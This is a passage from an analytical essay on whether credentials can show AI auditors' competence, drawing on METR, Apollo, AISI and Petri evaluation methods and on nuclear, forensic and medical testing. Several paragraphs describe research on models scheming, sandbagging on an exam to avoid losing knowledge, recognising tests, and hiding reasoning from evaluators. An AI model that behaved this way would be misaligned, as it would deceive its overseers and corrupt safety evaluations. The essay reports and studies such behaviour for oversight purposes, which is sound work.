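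METR's change of software in January 2026 is a small test of how much an auditor's tools matter. It switched from Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, to the AI Security Institute's Inspect. An auditor who knew only Vivaria would have had to learn a new system, but the results hardly changed. On the new tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. On the older tasks, two of five models did significantly better with Vivaria, and METR thinks Vivaria's scaffold may have drawn out slightly more of their ability. The choice of tools can therefore affect a result, and detecting this took a comparison of the two systems and some ordinary statistics.

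Management auditors depend more on skills that change slowly. They need to interview staff, notice when two accounts conflict, trace a claim back to a record, and ask for evidence that a company hasn't offered. A risk manager who skips a review and fills in the form afterwards leaves much the same traces in an AI company as in a bank. Knowledge of the law goes out of date faster. ISO/IEC 42006 requires an audit team to know the law that applies to AI, and that wording will still be valid in 2030. But an auditor who last studied the subject in 2025 would not know about the Illinois audit requirement.

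For the same reason, premise 1 fits examinations and training courses better than the general wording of ISO/IEC 42006. A course has to cover particular laws, tools and examples.

Designing a good evaluation may be among the most durable skills. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations for METR's November update, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If this continues, AI will take over much of the work of running tests before it can decide which tests are worth running. But the same update shows how quickly models improve at other tasks, so this is weak evidence about what they will be able to do in four years.

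### How much would be left after four years?

A simple formula can show what the objection depends on. Let s be the share of an auditor's knowledge that is perishable, and let h be its half-life, the time in which half of that share goes out of date. After t months without any further learning:

share still current = (1 − s) + s·2^(−t/h)

If half of an auditor's knowledge is perishable, with a half-life of 12 months, then four years is four half-lives. One sixteenth of the perishable half is still current by then, which is about 3% of the auditor's total knowledge. The other half lasts, so about 53% of the total is still current. The table gives the result after four years for other values.

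| Perishable share (s) | Half-life 6 months | Half-life 12 months | Half-life 24 months | Half-life 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 81% | 85% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 53% | 63% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 25% | 40% | 60% |

Shortening the half-life h from 12 months to 6 barely changes the result, because nearly all of the perishable knowledge is out of date in either case. The perishable share s matters much more. With a half-life of 12 months, raising s from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the proportion of knowledge that is still current from 81% to 25%.

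For a credential that is already four years old, how much of the job relied on perishable knowledge in the first place matters more than whether AI progress has recently sped up. Many people arguing about premise 2 nevertheless cite evidence of faster progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), for example, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Such acceleration might well shorten h.

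The half-life matters a great deal for a new credential. One year after qualifying, a model tester with a perishable share of 0.8 would find 77% of their knowledge still current if the half-life were 24 months, but only 40% if it were 6 months. If the half-life is that short, an annual refresher course would come too late to prevent most of the loss.

METR's upkeep of its tasks gives a crude estimate of h for test materials. Of the 170 tasks in its original set, METR removed 15 and changed 53 over about ten months, leaving 60% as they were. At that rate, METR would change or remove half the set within about 14 months. This probably overstates how fast the tasks aged, since METR was mostly fixing confusing instructions, faulty scoring and tasks that were easy to cheat on. It is also weak evidence of how fast people's knowledge goes out of date, because a tester who learned from a task that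 METR later repaired may have learned something that is still true.

The formula leaves out the new things an auditor has to learn. Suppose the job required 100 things in 2022, of which 53 are still current in 2026, and it now requires 120. An auditor who knew all 100 in 2022 and has learned nothing since would know 44% of what is needed. Testing models that act as agents is one new requirement, and someone who trained by testing chatbots may never have had reason to build a sandbox.

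The formula also gives every piece of knowledge equal weight. An auditor who has lost only a fifth of their knowledge might have lost the part needed to find a dangerous flaw. But ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to keep their knowledge up to date, so a conscientious auditor's knowledge should be more current than the estimates in the table.

### Evidence from other technical jobs

Economists have measured how skills go out of date in other jobs, and the rates they found are much slower than a 12-month half-life. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used online job advertisements to measure how the skills employers request in each occupation had changed since 2007. Technical jobs changed especially quickly. Graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering start out earning considerably more than other graduates, but this advantage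 shrinks by around half in the first ten years. Deming and Noray attribute this to newer graduates arriving with newer skills while some of the older workers' skills lose value.

Pay is an indirect measure of competence. The pay advantage could also shrink because graduates in other subjects gain experience and move into well-paid management jobs. An engineer whose preferred programming language is no longer widely used may be less in demand but no worse at finding faults.

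A later study by Boston Consulting Group and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, counted the skills directly. *Shifting Skills, Moving Targets, and Remaking the Workforce* (2022) reported that 37% of the top 20 skills requested for the average American job had changed since 2016. If that took five years and the rate was steady, the half-life would be about seven and a half years. Even if all of a worker's skills went out of date at that rate, about 69% would still be current after four years.

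The average job includes a lot of work that changes slowly by the standards of AI auditing, so auditors' knowledge probably has a shorter half-life. How much shorter is unclear, because there seems to be no comparable study of AI auditors. Researchers could get a first estimate by giving the same up-to-date tasks to auditors who qualified in different years and have trained little since. If those who qualified in 2023 found almost as many flaws as those who qualified in 2026, premise 2 would matter much less than the growth of AI capabilities suggests.

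## Do the skills for assessing new AI systems arise inside the companies that build them?

An outside auditor might fail to notice that a model deliberately does badly on safety tests for several reasons. A developer may have invented a technique that would have caught this and kept it private. The auditor may have read about a suitable technique but not know how to make it work. Or the auditor may know how to use it but have only a public chat window, when the technique requires access to the model's internals. The only person at the audit firm who could have done the job may also have left for a better-paid post at a developer.

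Premise 3 is that new skills for assessing AI arise inside frontier developers and reach outsiders late. It conflates four issues that need different remedies: unpublished knowledge, practical know-how, access and pay. An auditor with ideal training would still fail if they could use only the chat window, so a lack of access is not evidence against a competence standard.

### Where six methods came from

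METR's time horizon measure came from outside the companies that build AI systems. It requires running a model on a set of tasks, but not access to the model's internals. The main expense was human labour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* draws on more than 800 attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours. The statistics come from psychometrics, the study of how to measure human abilities, and METR credits an earlier writer, Ngo, with the idea of expressing AI ability in terms of how long tasks take people. Other outsiders, including the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, have since refined the method.

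Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, developed tests for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding this from the people in charge. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early set of 14 tasks that tested whether the model could reason about itself and about what others believe. Later tests gave a model a job on a computer and let it discover from the files that its developers' goals differed from the one it had been given. In one, the model takes a ten-question exam and finds a document warning that the developers will remove some of its knowledge if it scores too well.

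Apollo then noticed that some models seemed to recognise these tests as tests. In Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* (2025), a second model searched the tested model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to 33% of runs of one version of the exam. Models that don't reason in writing before they answer made them in 1% of runs or fewer, but Apollo couldn't tell whether these models were unaware of the test or just hadn't mentioned it. The measurement therefore depends on seeing a model's reasoning, which its developer can withhold. Apollo built on earlier work, including a study by Laine and colleagues of whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use.

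The UK government's AISI built cyber ranges and the software to run tests on them. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from scouting the network to stealing data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that testers group the steps into nine milestones, so a model that gets halfway earns a partial score. Much of the skill needed to build such a range is knowing how attackers move through real networks, which security firms and governments understood long before chatbots existed.

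AISI's testing software, Inspect, has been public since May 2024 (UK government, 2024). Its history counts against premise 3, because a public body supplied the software to developers. UK AISI reports that frontier developers have contributed code to Inspect, and *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) notes that Anthropic's auditing tool, Petri, is built on it. Apollo dropped its in-house software after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build.

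Petri is the clearest example of these skills arising inside a company that builds AI. Anthropic developed it through its Fellows programme and released it in October 2025. One AI model, the auditor, simulates the users and software tools that a target model interacts with, and tries to draw out a behaviour such as flattery or deception. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript. Anthropic had already used Petri to assess Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by the end of September, so it had the tool before outsiders did. AISI later made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit whose founder had created Inspect.

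Methods for reading a model's internals have a more complicated history. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a single neuron, or unit of the network, may respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a neuron that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An earlier Anthropic paper had suggested that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap.

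A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the overlapping concepts. It takes a list of activations x and approximates it as a sum of features:

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Each f is a fixed pattern of activations, and each c is a number, zero or more, for how strongly that pattern is present in a given piece of text. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity as small as possible:

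‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

The first term grows when the approximation is poor, and the second grows when many features are active at once. α sets the balance between them. If the training works, it produces a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time, and a person can label many of them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found one that was active only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly made the model less likely to continue with the letter "s". An auditor might hope to find a feature for deception in the same way and watch for it during a test.

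Cunningham and colleagues list no frontier developer among their affiliations, and they published in September 2023, shortly before Bricken and colleagues published Anthropic's paper on 4 October. But Cunningham's team was working on a problem that Anthropic had described, and scored its features with a method that OpenAI had published. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that others had investigated the approach independently. Neither team needed a frontier model. Cunningham's team used Pythia, a family of small open models, and Anthropic used a one-layer model with 512 neurons.

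| Method | Who developed it | First published | Access needed | Where it began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR | March 2025 | Running the model on tasks | Outside |
| Tests for scheming and for awareness of being tested | Apollo Research | 2024 and March 2025 | Running the model as an agent; its written reasoning, for awareness | Outside |
| Inspect | AISI | May 2024 | Running the model | Outside |
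| Cyber range (The Last Ones) | AISI | 2026 | Running the model as an agent | Outside |
| Sparse autoencoders | Cunningham and colleagues; Bricken and colleagues | September and October 2023 | The model's activations; small open models were enough to develop the method | Both |
| Petri | Anthropic | October 2025 | Running the model | Inside |

Four of the six methods began outside the developers, so premise 3 is false as a general claim. It holds for Petri and partly for sparse autoencoders. But the table is biased towards outsiders because it can include only published methods. A developer that finds a good way to catch models cheating on tests may have reason to keep it secret, since a published description could end up in the next model's training data. The six are also well-known methods rather than a random sample, so the two-thirds share is not an estimate of how many methods start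 outside.

### What developers see first

The leading developers have stronger models than those they have released, so their staff are the first to see how a new model behaves. Suppose a new model disguises its reasoning whenever its inputs suggest a test. The developer's staff could notice this in daily use, build a check for it and spend months improving the check before anyone else could run the model. Equally able outsiders might still be behind because they would have had no such model to practise on. This is the best argument for premise 3, and pointing to the origins of older methods does little to rebut it.

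Automated auditing could widen developers' lead over outside auditors. According to *When No Benchmark Exists*, Petri's makers found that the auditor model's ability limits how effective the auditing is. A developer can use its best unreleased model as the auditor, while an outsider has to use one that is on sale. Dish, an add-on to Petri, makes tests more realistic by using the target's real standing instructions and the software around it in actual use. The developer already has both, but an outside auditor may have to ask for them.

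How much the developer's head start matters depends on how soon outsiders get the model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, published around the time of the model's release, reports that evaluators at Anthropic, AISI and Apollo had all found the model significantly better than earlier ones at recognising tests. The outside evaluators found this at about the same time as Anthropic's own staff, very probably because Anthropic had given them access before the release. With early access, they did not need to have worked at Anthropic to spot the new behaviour.

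Outsiders also have the advantage of seeing models from several companies. Apollo Research argues that competition and antitrust concerns probably limit each developer's audit team to its own systems. Apollo's study of test awareness, by contrast, compared Claude models with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. An auditor who has found a failure in one company's model knows to look for it in models from other companies, whose staff may never have seen it.

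Developers could easily provide better evidence on premise 3 by publishing, for each assessment method, the date their staff first used it and the date outsiders first could. For Petri, the gap may have been a few weeks if Sonnet 4.5 was its first serious use, or much longer if Anthropic had been relying on earlier versions. A typical gap of a few weeks would matter little for a competence standard, but a gap of a year would mean that even auditors who read everything published were using methods a year behind the developers'.

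### What auditors can't learn from a paper

A published method may still be hard to use. The sociologist Harry Collins studied this problem in the early 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to copy a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had first operated in 1968 and that had stayed secret for two years. For *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), he interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded with written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a place with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Someone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

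In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives an example of what the written accounts left out. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance (resistance to sudden changes in current). Circuit diagrams don't show wire length, so someone working only from a correct diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser wouldn't work. Someone who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

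Know-how that people can't fully put into words is called tacit knowledge. The laser builders often didn't know themselves which details mattered, so they weren't simply hiding what they knew. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be cut very precisely. A second laboratory found them impossible to make. Two others built working lasers, one with electrodes shaped roughly with a file and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

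Collins also found deliberate secrecy. Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little. One described this as telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A rule requiring developers to disclose their methods might help with this secrecy, but it would help much less with know-how that their own staff can't describe.

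AI testing has some tacit knowledge too. Bricken and colleagues found no simple metric that satisfied them for judging whether their sparse autoencoder was working. They judged that more training data made the features "subjectively" sharper. They wrote an appendix of advice for others, but a newcomer would still have to learn what a sharp feature looks like. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that the results of automated auditors such as Petri can depend on the background material they receive, so a person who no longer has to conduct the test conversations may still need skill in briefing the auditor model.

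AISI describes much of the infrastructure behind serious testing as "rarely documented" and says that every team builds it from scratch. In 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook to change this, with guidance on isolating dangerous tests, managing the connections to developers' models and running many tests at once. It should save new teams a lot of work. But a manual can include only what its writers know to be important. Collins mentions an unusually detailed article on the laser, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements.

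The comparison with lasers has limits. A team that downloads Inspect gets an exact copy of the program, whereas each laboratory had to build its own laser. The copy preserves some know-how that a written description would lose. Collins also admits that a new experimental field was probably an unusually good place to find tacit knowledge.

In another respect, auditors are worse off than the laser builders, who knew when they had failed because a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins later studied physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, who couldn't agree on whether a working detector should detect any. Similarly, an auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model may not know whether a competent audit would have found something.

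Know-how can also spread slowly in measurement, which is closer to an auditor's job than building is. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a Russian measurement of the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. Western scientists could not repeat the measurement until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them. If know-how in AI testing took even a tenth as long to spread, or about two years, the models would have changed several times before it arrived.

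The laser builders needed contact with someone who had made a laser work. For several of the methods in the table, the people with the equivalent experience are at METR, Apollo or AISI, so none of this shows that the know-how is inside frontier developers. A posting to a developer is one way to arrange the contact, but a posting to AISI would probably be better for learning to build a cyber range.

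Collins's evidence is more worrying for training courses, because nobody in the study learned to build the laser from a middleman who hadn't built one. Two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" failed. A course on testing models, taught by people who have only read about it, might produce auditors who can pass an examination but can't test models well.

### Skill without access

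Stein and colleagues treat competence, access and capacity (staff and money) as separate resources that an auditor has to build. They advise auditors to develop methods on open models, whose internals anyone can examine, and then transfer those methods to closed models. Cunningham and colleagues had already worked this way with Pythia, an open model. But their skill would be largely useless in an audit of a closed frontier model if the developer refused to share the model's activations. In at least one experiment with planted flaws, whether a team succeeded depended on its access.

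According to Brundage and colleagues, when developers share non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also say developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Access takes time even when a developer is willing. METR, for example, has to set up access controls for an unreleased model and fix problems with its unfamiliar interface before it can begin testing.

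Apollo's early work on GPT-4o shows how hard it can be to tell whether a limited test reflects a lack of skill. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, but the *GPT-4o System Card* adds that Apollo used basic agents and made only a modest effort to bring out the model's full ability. The reason could be limited time, limited access or the state of the art in 2024. Someone who saw only the result could not tell which, and might wrongly conclude that the testers lacked skill.

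Auditors who lack access to frontier models can also fall behind in skill over time. An audit team that never works with the internals of a frontier model cannot learn how they differ from those of a small open one. Bricken and colleagues studied a single-layer network, and nobody could have known from their paper alone which difficulties would appear in a model many thousands of times larger. Premise 3 is right on this point, but the cause is lack of access, which a better examination would not fix.

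Auditors may lack both the skill and the access that the most demanding audits require. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, each giving the auditor deeper access and leaving less to take on trust than the one below. They place the best current practice at the lowest level. The highest level would rule out serious deception by the company, but neither it nor the level below it is yet technically or organisationally feasible. Developers have no finished method for audits at these two levels, so outsiders can't be behind in learning it.

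### How many skilled evaluators are there?

There seem to be no published figures for 2025 or 2026 on how many people can test a frontier model well, what they earn, or how many move between evaluators and developers. This is a serious gap because pay could make premise 3 look true even if people learned the skills elsewhere. If developers hired most of the people who learned to test models at METR or AISI, a researcher surveying the field would find the best evaluators inside the companies and might conclude that the companies had trained them.

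The evidence on how evaluation staff move between employers is anecdotal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* has 26 authors. Two had left METR by the version that lists their new employers, which were Anthropic and a company called Ohm Chip. Two departures is a small number, and the listing doesn't show why either person left.

Evidence on capacity is slightly better. METR warns that its limited capacity may lead it to measure models late or skip them. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR also chooses models partly by research interest, so not every gap is due to a shortage of staff. But three notable models from three developers is a lot for one of the best-known evaluators to leave unmeasured when six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of the year.

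Another rough indicator is the number of people who have contributed code to Inspect, which rose from just over 50 in late 2024 to more than 240 in 2026. This suggests that more people have some practical experience with testing software, but the count includes staff of frontier developers and treats someone who corrected one line the same as someone who designed a test. AISI's *Fourth progress report* put its technical team at more than 30 researchers in May 2024. Stein and colleagues estimated that year that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees.

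People entering the field largely teach themselves. ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025) reports a discussion held by the British accountancy body. In that discussion, Cari Miller, who runs an AI governance research centre, said "There's no university course for this". Gareth James, a partner at the accountancy firm EY, thought anyone who assesses an AI system should also have helped to build one. EY gives its staff this experience by letting them build AI tools for the firm's own use. This is a sensible way to learn how AI projects go wrong, and it doesn't depend on a frontier developer, but it would teach staff much less about how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability.

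Even METR, which invented the time horizon, is still learning how to calculate it. In March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the time horizons of recent models, and the correction lowered some of them by 20%. METR (2026) explains that curve-fitting choices matter more now that the strongest models pass most of its tasks. Few people have enough experience with the method to notice an error like this. If one of them leaves for a developer, the evaluator loses someone who can teach the method as well as run tests, and Collins's study of laboratories suggests that a teacher may be harder to replace than a tester.

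## Can auditors be qualified by what they find instead of by what they have studied?

According to step 4 of the objection, a credential does not show that its holder can find the flaws that matter. Researchers can test this by giving credential holders cases with known answers and counting how many they get right, as they have done with nuclear inspectors since the 1970s. The American nuclear industry now uses performance-based qualification, in which people earn permission to do a job by reaching a set score on realistic tasks with known answers.

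### Certified inspectors and cracked steel

Inspectors check the steel vessel that holds a nuclear reactor's core, and the vessel's pipes, for cracks by sending ultrasound into the metal and studying the echoes. The edges of a weld also produce echoes, and much of the skill is in telling these from cracks. An inspector who reports no cracks may have examined undamaged steel or missed a crack, and the report looks the same either way. Model testers have the same problem when they fail to get dangerous help out of a model.

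American inspectors follow a code for boilers and pressure vessels that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes. Early editions of the code's Section XI, first issued in 1970, prescribed the work in detail, from the angle of the probe to the echoes an inspector had to record. The drafters assumed that detailed rules would make inspections reliable but had not tested this, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII*. Employers certified their own inspectors under guidelines that called for training, written examinations and, for the two lower grades, a practical test. Each employer decided how demanding to be, so minimum competence varied a great deal.

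The PISC trials, an international series that began in 1976, tested inspectors on steel with known flaws. In PISC I, teams examined thick plates of reactor steel with deliberately placed flaws, and results differed substantially with the type of flaw and the procedure. PISC II, in the early 1980s, found that good detection was possible but that teams measured the depth of flaws poorly. PISC III ran until 1996 and extended the trials to pipes and human factors. In one part, inspectors found between 67% and 96% of the flaws, according to *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008), a review by the Electric Power Research Institute.

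A British trial called PANI used specimens with more awkward shapes, and some of the flaws were small compared with the probe. Its 16 operators were well qualified, but the best three found only 14 of the 20 flaws (70%) and the worst found six (30%). A detection rate depends on the flaws as well as the person, so these figures don't show that the British operators were less skilled. According to the review, the two sets of results are consistent once the harder British specimens are taken into account.

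Better instructions did not solve the problem. In the early 1980s an American government laboratory trained teams in an improved procedure with more effective equipment, but the teams did little better in blind tests afterwards. No procedure could describe precisely how to tell a crack from a harmless echo. Collins's laser builders had the same difficulty, because nobody had managed to write down the know-how they needed.

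### Testing the inspector

In 1989 ASME published Appendix VIII, which requires inspectors to prove themselves on specimens with known flaws. Candidates aren't told where the flaws are, and they have to find nearly all of them without raising many false alarms. The appendix leaves much of the method open. For example, it allows any way of calibrating the equipment as long as the inspection achieves the required results.

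Appendix VIII did not replace ordinary qualifications. A companion appendix still sets minimum hours of training and experience, as a separate EPRI report notes. The drafters meant the new test as a screen to confirm that the training had worked, so they thought a fairly small test would be enough.

Many experienced, certified inspectors failed tests of this kind. On an earlier test for one type of crack, 19% to 34% of candidates passed the detection part at the first attempt in 1985–87. EPRI found that first-time pass rates on realistic tests were rarely above 50%. The oil industry had similar results, with 136 passes in 295 attempts at an American Petroleum Institute test. Among 32 candidates for the nuclear tests, those with more years of experience did no better.

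This is good evidence for the weak reading of step 4, that a credential doesn't prove ability. It is less good evidence for the strong reading, that a credential is hardly evidence of ability, because nearly everyone who took these tests was already certified, and uncertified beginners might have done far worse. Comparing 32 experienced people also shows little about the difference between ten years of experience and none.

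A candidate could also fail without missing the most dangerous flaws. In one set of tests on reactor vessels, every candidate, including those who failed, found every crack at least a quarter of an inch deep. An auditor could likewise fail a strict test by missing only minor problems. Those who test AI auditors should therefore report which flaws each candidate missed, or at least give more weight to the serious ones.

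Inspectors' detection rates for cracks in stainless steel pipes rose steadily between 1981 and 2001. Their certification hardly changed in that time, so it can't explain the improvement. Testing inspectors probably helped by showing who needed more training, but procedures and equipment also improved.

Performance tests have not prevented every failure. At the North Anna plant in Virginia, workers preparing a weld for repair found five cracks that inspectors had missed. A person who passes still has to work the same way on site, under conditions that resemble the test.

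Introducing the tests was also slow. The first candidates took them in 1994, five years after ASME published the appendix, and the industry did not plan to finish the last components until November 2002. The NRC report says the code still "struggles to keep up" with advances in ultrasonic equipment.

### Announced and unannounced tests in laboratories

American rules require medical laboratories to test five samples three times a year for most regulated tests, and to get at least four right each time. A laboratory that was right only half the time would pass a single round about 19% of the time, but all three rounds in a year less than 1% of the time. Frequent small tests can therefore catch many of the unreliable laboratories that one large test would catch.

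Laboratory staff usually know which samples are tests and may take more care over them. In a 1977 study described in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019), researchers sent laboratories some announced test samples and others disguised as routine work. The laboratories reported more false negatives and more false positives on the disguised samples. Auditors will probably also do better on a qualifying test they know about than in ordinary work.

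The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas tries to avoid this by slipping invented cases into its analysts' normal work. Its quality staff make up a suspect and an offence, prepare the evidence, and send it through the police property room. By the end of 2018 they had submitted 973 such cases. Analysts had completed 901, all satisfactorily, and recognised only 51 as tests.

The reasons analysts gave for suspecting a test show how hard it is to fake a case. Some forms had handwriting too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. One crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. The centre gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and fines them a dollar for a wrong guess, which helps it make later cases more convincing.

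A perfect record also depends on which answers count as satisfactory. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes 51 blind cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match. But they answered "inconclusive" in 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer, and in 74% of those where the items came from different guns. The centre accepts "inconclusive" when the evidence is poor, and it had deliberately made many of the cases hard.

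If a test counted only wrong answers, an examiner who always said "inconclusive" would get a perfect score. AI auditors could get the same score by writing that they had found no evidence of a problem but could not rule one out. A qualifying test should count such an answer as a miss when the material contained enough evidence to find the flaw.

Blind tests would be harder to arrange for AI auditors. Houston aims for about 5% of each section's casework, which in 2018 meant 14 blind cases a month in toxicology. At that rate, an audit firm that did six audits a year would get a blind one about every three years. A company would also have to pose as an ordinary client for weeks, with staff who could answer questions about an invented problem. Blind tests would better suit smaller, repeated tasks such as reading transcripts of a model's behaviour, because an organiser could mix a few prepared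 transcripts in with the real ones.

### What credentials do predict

Medicine offers better evidence for credentials. Medical Xpress (2024) reports a study of newly trained hospital doctors who had taken the American Board of Internal Medicine's certification exam. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors during training showed no significant link with deaths.

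This result suggests that watching people work, as ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires for new auditors, is not always a better check than a written examination. Surgery may be different, since an observer can see much of a surgeon's skill. Birkmeyer and colleagues found a direct link between surgeons' technical skill and their complication rates, according to *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*.

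Licensing examinations show a similar pattern. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, studied 150,907 hospital patients in Pennsylvania. After adjusting for differences such as the patients' age and illness, they found that a one standard deviation higher score for the doctor was associated with 6% lower odds of death. About 2.7% of the patients died, so the difference is roughly 1.5 deaths per 1,000 patients.

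That is a small effect, but differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death. Even a perfect measure of a doctor's skill could not have predicted most of the deaths. The same would be true of AI auditors, because serious accidents depend mostly on the company being audited. A weak link between auditors' credentials and later accidents would therefore not prove that the credentials were worthless.

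Evidence on holding a certificate is more mixed. Abulela and colleagues found no significant difference in patient deaths between board-certified doctors and other doctors. The review *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* describes two studies with different results. In one, certified doctors gave heart-attack patients the recommended care more often but did not have fewer patient deaths. In the other, certified doctors did have fewer deaths. In Japan, certified surgeons had about 22% lower odds of losing a patient in major liver and pancreas operations in 2020, based on figures in *Trends in the Outcomes of Advanced Hepatobiliary‐Pancreatic Surgery*. Some of that gap may come from the hospitals where certified surgeons work.

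Some of this research comes from interested parties. The board-examination study's lead author works for the board, and some of Abulela's co-authors work for an owner of the licensing examination. Still, several studies have similar results, so the strong reading of step 4 is too sweeping for medicine.

The kind of credential seems to matter, since examination scores had some predictive value for doctors but years of experience had none for the 32 nuclear inspectors. If AI auditing is similar, a good examination would be better evidence of competence than the four years of IT or data protection work that ISO/IEC 42006 requires. But knowledge of how to test frontier models probably changes faster than medical knowledge, so the examination's questions would need updating more often.

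### How many flaws does a test need?

Suppose an auditor finds each flaw with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of finding all the flaws in a test with n flaws is pⁿ. The organisers want n to be large enough that an auditor whose detection rate is only p would rarely find them all. If C is the confidence they want, pⁿ must be no more than 1 − C. The smallest test that achieves this has

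n = ln(1 − C) / ln(p)

flaws, rounded up. To show a detection rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence, an auditor has to find 14 flaws out of 14. Showing at least 90% takes 29 out of 29. The 95% means that an auditor whose rate was exactly 80% or 90% would have at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that 95% of the people who pass are good enough, since that also depends on how many weak candidates take the test.

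Good auditors would often fail these tests. Someone who finds 95% of flaws on average would find 29 out of 29 only 23% of the time (0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.23). Allowing one miss helps a little, but the test then needs 46 flaws to keep out weak candidates as reliably.

| Detection rate to show, with 95% confidence | Misses allowed | Flaws needed | Chance of passing for an auditor who finds 95% | Chance of passing for an auditor who finds 99% |
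|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 14 | 49% | 87% |
| 80% | 1 | 22 | 70% | 98% |
| 90% | 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 90% | 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |

A test would need roughly 200 flaws to show a detection rate of at least 90% while still giving an auditor whose true rate is 95% a four-in-five chance of passing. A regulator therefore has to choose between running a very large test, accepting a lower standard of proof, and failing many good auditors.

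The nuclear industry accepted a lower standard of proof. Most candidates for the reactor vessel tests have to find every one of seven to ten flaws. By the formula, finding ten out of ten shows a detection rate of at least 74% with 95% confidence, and finding seven out of seven shows only 65%. The NRC report explains that the drafters thought larger tests would take too many specimens and too much of the candidates' time. They could also rely on the candidates' earlier training. AI auditing has less such training, so a regulator has less reason to accept a test with only seven flaws.

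Houston's forensic biology section had completed 16 blind cases without a mistake by the end of 2018. By the same arithmetic, we can be 95% confident only that the section gets at least 83% of such cases right.

All these figures hold only if the flaws in the test are typical of the flaws that matter. In the PANI trial, the share of operators who found a particular flaw ranged from 6% to 100%. A candidate could find 29 easy flaws and still be likely to miss a hard one. If an AI audit test contained equal numbers of missing signatures and hidden model behaviours, a single score would be a poor measure of the ability to find either. Separate scores would be more useful, but the test would need enough flaws of each kind.

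### Why the test must include sound systems

An auditor with no skill could find 29 out of 29 flaws by reporting a flaw in every system. The test therefore has to include systems without flaws and measure how often the auditor reports a flaw in them. Houston does this with blood samples, and *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that 89 of 317 blind cases contained no alcohol.

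False alarms can come from bad technique as well as from guessing. In a trial at US Air Force workshops, inspectors coated parts with a fluorescent dye that collects in cracks. In one inspection the dye dried on the surface, and the inspector reported cracks in 232 of 240 places that had none, according to EPRI. An AI auditor might similarly raise false alarms by treating every refusal to answer as evidence that a model was hiding something.

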